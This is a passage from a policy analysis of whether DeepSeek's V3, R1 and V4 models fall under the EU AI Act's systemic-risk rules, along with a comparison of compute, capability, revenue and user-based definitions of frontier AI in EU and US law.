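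The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than six months after R1's release. The Commission does not consider high-impact capabilities to be a fixed level, so the standard had risen by then. GPT-5, released that August, scored nearly 11 points higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index, or about nine months of progress at the usual pace. DeepSeek's May update of R1 probably narrowed the gap, but even the newer V3.1 was well behind the best American models in CAISI's tests.

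V3 and R1 therefore most likely never had high-impact capabilities while the rules applied. The Act's compute threshold may have missed a frontier model in January 2025, but it imposed no duties on anyone then.

### The designation criteria applied to R1

Designation is a broader route than the capability test. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can place a model in the class if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must consider.

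| Criterion | R1 | Supports designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion active | Yes, by the total |
| Quality or size of the data set | 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining | Yes, similar to Llama 3.1 |
| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP; about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's method | No |
| Types of input and output | Text only | Slightly against |
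| Benchmarks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Close behind o1 on benchmarks, equal in mathematics | Mostly yes |
| Reach among EU businesses | No reliable count | Unclear |
| Registered end-users | No reliable EU count | Probably yes |

The annex does not assign weights to its criteria. Under Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission bases its decision on an overall assessment. It could therefore designate R1 despite the low compute figure, but it would have to explain why the other criteria outweighed compute.

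The reach criterion comes closest to a fixed test. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The provider of a closed model can count these users from its own accounts, but DeepSeek's accounts would give too low a figure for R1 because other companies can offer the model too. According to CSIS, Microsoft's cloud service and the German company Aleph Alpha were among those that soon did. Since the criterion concerns the model's availability, it seems reasonable to count their customers too.

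A study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes using the number of people who interact with a model as an indicator of systemic risk, and considers measuring it through user interfaces and programming interfaces. People who use private copies are harder to count. A bank that runs R1 on its own servers uses neither of DeepSeek's interfaces, so DeepSeek would have no record of use by the bank's employees.

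The study's reason for measuring reach is that some risks, such as those from a biased model, grow with the number of users even if the model is well behind the frontier. This fits the words "or an impact" in Article 51, but it fits less well with the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A company could raise this mismatch in court if the Commission designated its model for popularity alone. The objection would be weaker for R1, which was popular but also close to the frontier when it came out.

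Poor safeguards are not among the criteria. Caroli cites early tests by the security company Enkrypt AI, which found R1 to be 11 times more vulnerable than o1 to producing harmful content. Enkrypt sells security products, so its figure warrants some caution, though Caroli reports that other testers found similar problems. Even if the figure is right, it is more relevant to how DeepSeek should manage R1's risks than to whether R1 belongs in the class. Similarly, when a provider whose model is above the threshold asks for an exception, the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to grant it.

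According to Out-Law, the Commission was highly likely to consider DeepSeek for designation. Caroli saw a drawback because other developers could copy R1's methods and produce many more systemic-risk models. Lawmakers had assumed that only a handful of providers would have models in this class. The Commission would have to decide separately on each systemic-risk model below the threshold, probably after the developer had released the weights.

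### What designation would change

As an ordinary general-purpose model, R1 probably qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption. Its MIT licence grants all the freedoms the Act requires, and DeepSeek has published the weights and architecture.

Caroli doubted that R1 met the further condition that its provider must not monetise it. Under the recitals, monetisation can include using personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed the company to use personal data to meet legal obligations and to perform tasks in the public interest.

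The European Commission's later guidelines make monetisation less of a problem for DeepSeek. They treat data collection as monetisation when people must provide data to access or use the model. Users of DeepSeek's app provide personal data, but anyone can avoid the app by downloading the weights. The guidelines also let providers sell optional services alongside a free model.

A systemic-risk model loses the exemption, however open its licence.

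| Duty | R1 with the open-source exemption | R1 after designation |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
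| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protection | No | Yes |

Some of the added duties would achieve little for a model that anyone can already download. DeepSeek could add safeguards to its own chatbot, but users could remove them from a private copy. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but DeepSeek has no way to retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Designation would mainly affect DeepSeek's own service and any later versions it built from V3-Base.

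For breaches, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit would apply to DeepSeek unless its turnover exceeded €500 million.

DeepSeek could ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only for reasons that had arisen since the decision. Progress by other companies might be one. If high-impact capabilities mean those of the current leading models, a model that does not improve should eventually stop qualifying, unless the Commission bases the designation on the model's number of users.

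### The August 2027 date

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to V3 and R1, so DeepSeek does not yet have to publish a summary of their training data. Providers also don't have to retrain these models to undo past actions if that is impossible.

The Commission applies the later compliance deadline of 2027 to a model's entire lifecycle. V3.2 came out in December 2025, four months after the rules took effect, but it apparently has that deadline too because it continues the V3 lifecycle.

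Designation normally takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. The Commission has not explained how this fits with the August 2027 deadline for older models, but DeepSeek would presumably still have until then to comply. If so, designating R1 in 2025 or 2026 would have changed little in the short term. By the deadline, the model will be more than two and a half years old, which may be one reason the Commission has not made designating it a priority.

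V4 has no such delay, because DeepSeek pretrained it from scratch and released it in April 2026. The Commission expects a provider to estimate total compute before pretraining starts, keep checking it during training, and notify the Commission if the model is likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro's training compute was so close to that figure that DeepSeek could have concluded in good faith that it did not need to notify the Commission.

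If DeepSeek did notify the Commission, it could argue that V4-Pro is not among the most advanced models, since both DeepSeek and CAISI placed it months behind the leaders. DeepSeek would have to prove its case, and the stricter duties would apply while the Commission considered it. V4-Pro's position is almost the reverse of R1's, because it probably used enough compute to trigger the presumption but may have been further behind the frontier than R1 was at release.

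### The Commission's response since 2025

In questions and answers from early 2025, the European Commission wrote that it could change the threshold or add others through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It also promised more detail on how it would classify models.

That spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier cited two developments, DeepSeek's efficiency and the large number of models above 10^25 FLOP. Out-Law noted that these call for opposite changes to the threshold. Lowering it would account for DeepSeek's efficiency. Raising it would fit the political mood better, because US Vice-President JD Vance had attacked European regulation as paralysing and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. The Commission could address both developments by raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models and designating the few efficient ones it still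 wanted to cover.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines could not change the threshold, because that requires a delegated act, but they clarified what counts as training compute and when a provider has to notify the Commission. In practice, they confirmed that a developer in DeepSeek's position need not report a model below 10^25 FLOP.

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) released six studies by outside experts on classifying AI models, including the one on reach. The studies had informed the guidelines but do not represent the Commission's position.

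*Training Compute Thresholds*, one of the six, recommends using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. It advises against using a threshold to track a fixed level of capability, because efficiency gains make that increasingly difficult. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI's list already contained 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, so following this advice would probably have meant raising the threshold. V3 would have been even further below it. This is a sensible way to find the largest training runs, but a regulator would need another method to find unusually efficient models.

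Another of the studies, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), offers a possible solution by combining the results of several benchmarks into a single measure of capability. It weights each benchmark using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying factors behind many correlated scores. Under the proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reaches a threshold set by a reference model.

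The worked example by Hobbhahn and colleagues covers more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest problems in MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. To limit the work, they exempt models that do badly on individual benchmarks from the others. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and suggest ways to stop companies from deliberately scoring low.

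Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model but leave the choice to the regulator. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so V3 and R1 would probably both meet a GPT-4o standard. With o1 as the reference, V3 would probably fail. The method could supply the technical tools that the Commission has not yet specified, but someone would still have to decide how advanced a model must be to count as "most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues treat whether their method is suitable for legal classification as outside their scope.

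Six months after the Joint Research Centre released these studies, the Commission had still not promised to change the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, written for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. He saw the number of models above the threshold as the most pressing problem now, whereas DeepSeek had drawn attention to capable models below it.

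### The position in late 2026

The 2026 amendments left the 10^25 figure unchanged, and the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51 contains no additional benchmarks. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must therefore update the thresholds when needed, but it largely decides when that is. If the compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold a year, there is a strong case that an update is already necessary. However, the Commission could answer that the most advanced models still exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold still covers them.

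The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions neither a designation nor a change to the threshold. It reports that the 60-member scientific panel had recently held its first meeting. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but for most of that time no working panel existed to alert it about R1, so it would have had to act on its own initiative.

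Any contact between the AI Office and DeepSeek about these rules has stayed private. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice", but does not name the companies involved. It intends to use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough.

The contacts on public record between European regulators and DeepSeek are about privacy. According to CSIS, data protection authorities in countries including France, Germany and Ireland asked DeepSeek for information soon after R1's release. Italy's authority found the company's answers "totally insufficient" and blocked the app.

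A designation would be harder to keep private, because Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

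## Testing other definitions of the frontier on the same models

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several other definitions of the frontier. V3 and R1 would both have qualified under a much lower compute threshold, or under a capability test with a reference model that was easy to match. Both fall far below the thresholds in American law.

| Definition | Test in early 2025 | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
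| Lower compute threshold | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Inside, narrowly | Inside, narrowly |
| Higher compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Outside | Outside |
| Relative threshold | A tenth of the largest training run | Outside | Outside |
| Training compute adjusted for long answers | 10^25 FLOP after adjustment | Outside | Probably inside |
| Capability, easier reference | Match GPT-4o | Inside | Inside |
| Capability, harder reference | Match o1 | Outside | Borderline |
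| Developer's revenue | Over $500 million a year | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Developer's research spending | No agreed figure | Inside at $100 million | Inside at $100 million |

### A lower compute threshold

A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would only just include V3, which used 3.29 × 10^24 by the rule of thumb and about 4.0 × 10^24 by the fuller count. If the law kept the Commission's 30 per cent tolerance, DeepSeek could report a true total of 4.0 × 10^24 as 2.8 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. To be sure of including V3, a regulator would need a threshold nearer 2 × 10^24.

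A threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would fit how some experts use the word "frontier". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models and gives eight examples from March 2025. Three of them, R1, Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, are probably below 10^25 FLOP but above 3 × 10^24. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, Llama 3.3 took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens. QwQ-32B took about 3.5 × 10^24 if Alibaba used the same 18 trillion tokens as for Qwen2.5 72B. The report applies its definition loosely, though, since its list includes both OpenAI's o3 and the far weaker Llama 3.3.

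The lower threshold would also include many models that nobody regards as frontier models. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both took more compute to train than V3 but scored lower. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, provide a basis for estimating how many others there would be. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that, for example, have over 1,000 citations or cost more than $1 million to train. They found that developers spend roughly ten times as much total compute on models in each tenfold range of training compute as on models in the range below, so each range contains about the same number of models.

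For 2025 to 2028, they forecast 14 to 16 notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 covers about half of a tenfold range on a log scale, so it would add seven or eight models a year. The real number is probably higher, because the database leaves out many ordinary models, especially those far from the frontier.

The number of models above the existing threshold of 10^25 FLOP is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available ones in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. Some of these will never be on sale in Europe, so the AI Act would apply to fewer.

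A regulator could also lower the threshold on a schedule. If it started from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the formula would be:

threshold after t months = (2.1 × 10^25) / 3^(t/12)

When V3 came out 21 months later, the threshold would have been 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP used to train V3. But in early 2028 the threshold would fall to 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Nearly every provider of a general-purpose model would then have the strictest duties. A schedule like this tracks models as capable as GPT-4, which soon stop being the most advanced.

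### The 10^26 threshold in American law

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers had to notify the government before developing such a model, report how they protected its weights, and share the results of adversarial tests. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the threshold applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

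The training compute of V3 and R1 is 25 to 30 times below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and no plausible way of counting it reaches the threshold. All of DeepSeek's V3-based models together took about 6 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the highest illustrative figure for V3's development compute, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is about a third of the threshold.

With the threshold at 10^26, V3's match with Llama 3.1 405B is no longer a counterexample, because Llama is below the threshold too. So is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. When V3 came out at the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model from any country above 10^26. Grok 3, which xAI released a month after R1, is a problem for this definition because it scored about the same as R1, even though Epoch AI estimates that it is well above the threshold.

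State laws still use the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, New York copied its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but both laws stand unless Congress or the courts act.

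The New York State Legislature's amended text counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". R1's total would therefore include V3-Base's training compute, as it does in the EU, and would again be about 4 × 10^24. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, experiments or teacher models.

In New York, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model. Such a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. DeepSeek has neither duty for V3 or R1 because both models are below the compute threshold.

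New York's law also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, so an efficient model would stay outside the class until someone changed the definition. From 2028, the state office in charge must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

The first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined two kinds of frontier model, and the second looks as if it could have applied to DeepSeek. The first kind required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train. The second was any model distilled from a model of the first kind, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

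The bill defined compute cost as the price of the final training run at average published American cloud rates. V3 would exceed the $5 million threshold at any rate above $1.79 per GPU-hour, and DeepSeek assumed $2. R1's status is less clear because its further training cost only $294,000 by DeepSeek's method. It would exceed the threshold only if V3-Base's training counted as part of the final run.

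Cost alone did not make a distilled model count as frontier, because the model it learned from also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's internal R1 model, which wrote some of V3's training examples, was far below that. Even if DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, as some at OpenAI reportedly believed, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model that produced them was above the threshold. A regulator would have had to prove both that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's model and that the model used enough compute to qualify.

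Even then, the clause would not have affected DeepSeek, because the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. DeepSeek's $5.9 million for V3 and R1 is about 6 per cent of that. A company that made only cheap distilled models could therefore have produced a frontier model by the bill's definition without having any duties under the bill.

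Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended law, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has no distillation clause and no dollar threshold for individual models. The result for DeepSeek is the same under both versions.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

A relative threshold rises automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning examined one that includes every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. A major advantage is that the workload stays steady. They forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold through 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35, while the number passing a fixed threshold rises every year.

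Whether V3 was inside the frontier depends on which training run was the largest when V3 came out. If it was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold was a tenth of that, 3.8 × 10^24, and V3 was below it by the rule of thumb but above it by the fuller count. Kumar and Manning, however, put Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25, which raises the threshold to 5 × 10^24. V3 and R1 both fell about a fifth short of that, even by the fuller count.

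The gap became much larger when Grok 3 appeared in February 2025. The threshold rose to a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute, or 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about nine times R1's total. On Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would also have been just outside the frontier, at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, though it scored higher than Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index. Llama 3.1 405B, which was seven months old and much weaker, would have stayed inside.

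To include V3 and R1, the band would have to extend to about a factor of 90 below Grok 3's training compute, or almost two orders of magnitude. If each tenfold range holds about the same number of models, this would roughly double the class to around 30 notable models a year.

Developers would also have trouble knowing whether the definition covered their models. The threshold depends on a competitor's training run, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much compute they use. DeepSeek could calculate V3's training compute in advance, but it could not have known how much xAI would use for Grok 3. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures confidentially and announcing the threshold once or twice a year.

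### Capability tests

The complaint about DeepSeek is that training compute failed to predict what its models could do, so a definition based on testing capabilities addresses it most directly. Whether a model counts as frontier then depends on the reference model it is compared with, as in the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the Commission. V3 and R1 would probably both qualify if the reference were GPT-4o, but V3 would not qualify if it were o1. R1 would be borderline against o1, because the uncertainty ranges of their scores on Epoch AI's index just overlap.

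California's legislature considered combining a capability test with a compute test in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a May 2024 draft that covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This definition would have adjusted for efficiency gains without anyone changing the compute threshold. The legislature removed it from the final version.

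The draft would have been hard to apply to V3 because, at the end of 2024, there was no known model above 10^26 operations to compare it with. Grok 3 is the nearest substitute. R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index, so it would have qualified. The March 2025 version of V3 scored lower than Grok 3 but within the margin of error, and the original V3 would probably not have qualified.

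Bommasani and colleagues suggest three criteria for judging possible thresholds: when a developer can determine the result, how easily the developer can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. For DeepSeek's models, a capability test meets the third criterion better than compute does. Anyone can download R1 and repeat a benchmark, but the weights don't show how many tokens DeepSeek used in training.

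The main weakness of a capability test is its timing, because it can't be run until the model exists. It would have come too late to make DeepSeek protect V3's weights during training or select the training data differently. It could have come before DeepSeek published the weights, but only if an earlier rule had required DeepSeek to run the test.

Benchmarks also become less useful for telling models apart over time. V3 and its three Western rivals were already almost level on MMLU, so a small change in the passing mark would have moved all four across it at once. A regulator using a capability test would need to keep replacing benchmarks and deciding how new scores compare with old ones.

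A definition could be based on risk instead of general capability. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes are so uncertain that they tend to give a broad range rather than a clear cutoff. They treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, much as lawmakers treat compute as a proxy for capability. A risk-based definition would come closest to what regulators care about, but it would be the hardest to apply to R1.

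### Tests based on the developer or the users

New York's $500 million revenue test is meant to keep heavier duties off small companies. Used alone, it would probably have excluded DeepSeek in January 2025. The company has published no audited revenue, but it gives its weights away and was little known outside the field in 2024, so it is very unlikely to have earned $500 million that year.

The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so High-Flyer's revenue might matter more than DeepSeek's. R1 could then move in or out of the class as the hedge fund's revenue rose or fell, with no change in what the model can do.

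Research spending would be a better measure of DeepSeek. A threshold of $100 million in total research spending would probably have covered the company, judging by High-Flyer's reported investment and SemiAnalysis's estimate of the server costs, though its final training runs cost far less. But EU or New York regulators would struggle to check the accounts of a private Chinese company that shares its chips with a trading business. The threshold would also cover every model a large developer makes, however weak.

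DeepSeek was the main reason Bommasani and colleagues rejected general tests of company size. They argue it showed that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are also fairly small by measures such as staff numbers, while a size test might cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. If SemiAnalysis is right about DeepSeek's servers, the company may not be small in computing resources, but it is small in revenue and headcount.

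The number of users is another possible test, though DeepSeek can't count everyone who runs R1. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting figures from the sites that host models for download and from the companies that run them for customers. The download sites could report R1's downloads without DeepSeek's cooperation, although one download might serve a single hobbyist or a whole company. Like any measure of use, the number of users can be known only after a model is released.

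### Compute as a first filter

Many researchers who defend compute thresholds agree that compute is a poor measure of danger and want to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Pistillo and Villalobos describe thresholds as a way to preselect potentially dangerous models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* opposes using compute to make high-stakes decisions directly, and assigns separate functions to compute, capability and risk thresholds. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common initial metric for finding models that need further evaluation.

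The critics think compute is unreliable even for this. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who objects that many techniques that greatly improve performance are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training FLOP. R1 nearly fits her description, since its reinforcement learning greatly improved its mathematics but added very little compute. CERRE similarly warns about distillation and small specialised models.

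Pistillo and Villalobos also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a FLOP threshold encourages companies to get below it without making their models any less dangerous. V3 is weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek had other reasons to save compute, including cost and export controls. V3 also used only a third of the threshold, and a company trying to avoid the threshold could have gone much closer to it.

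The two researchers recommend improving the filter by taking into account the compute used in answering, for models that write long answers. They estimate that in mathematics and coding, increasing that compute by 5 to 6 orders of magnitude usually saves 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute. On DeepSeek's competition problems, R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. If the estimate is scaled down in proportion, this is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute, so R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would count as roughly 2 × 10^25.

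The adjustment would put R1 in the systemic-risk class and leave V3 outside, which matches their capabilities in mathematics quite well. But it extrapolates from figures for enormous increases to a small one, and it uses GPT-4o as the baseline because DeepSeek gave no comparable figure for V3. The result would also depend on the task and the user, because R1 writes far more on hard problems than on easy ones and users can limit the length of its answers. A regulator would have to specify a standard set of questions, which would make the compute threshold partly a benchmark.

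Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two sides, concluding that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. The weaknesses they list include efficiency gains, the shift of compute from training models to answering queries, and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

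They overstate one lesson from R1, though. They say that using more compute to answer questions reduces the compute needed to build a model of a given ability. The extra compute in answering explains R1's advantage over V3, but most of the saving in R1's total training compute came from the low compute used to pretrain V3-Base.

California's lawmakers presented SB 53 as carrying out the report's recommendations. Yet its heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both a training compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and the report advised against developer-level tests like the revenue one. Because a developer must exceed both, adding the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. A second test could bring in a model like R1 only if it were an alternative to the compute threshold, as designation is in the EU.

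The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with support from many governments, doesn't settle which definition of the frontier to use. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it collects scientific evidence for decision-makers and makes no specific policy recommendations.

Whether a filter that misses R1 still works depends on what happens to the models it selects. If the selected models only have to be tested, including a weak one by mistake does little harm, but leaving out a strong one means that nobody has to test it. A filter used this way should therefore have a threshold well below the training compute of the models that cause concern. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have selected V3 and R1 with a comfortable margin. By Kumar and Manning's figures, it would also add about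 15 notable models a year to those above 10^25, which seems manageable if each needs only a set of benchmarks.

The AI Act's threshold has larger consequences because it triggers duties well beyond testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* praises both Biden's order and the Act for using compute mainly as a filter, but this describes the order better, since most of its requirements were for information. Lowering the Act's threshold to 10^24 would apply the full set of duties to dozens of ordinary models. To use compute as a first filter, the EU would need two levels, with a low threshold that requires only testing and stricter duties that depend on the results.
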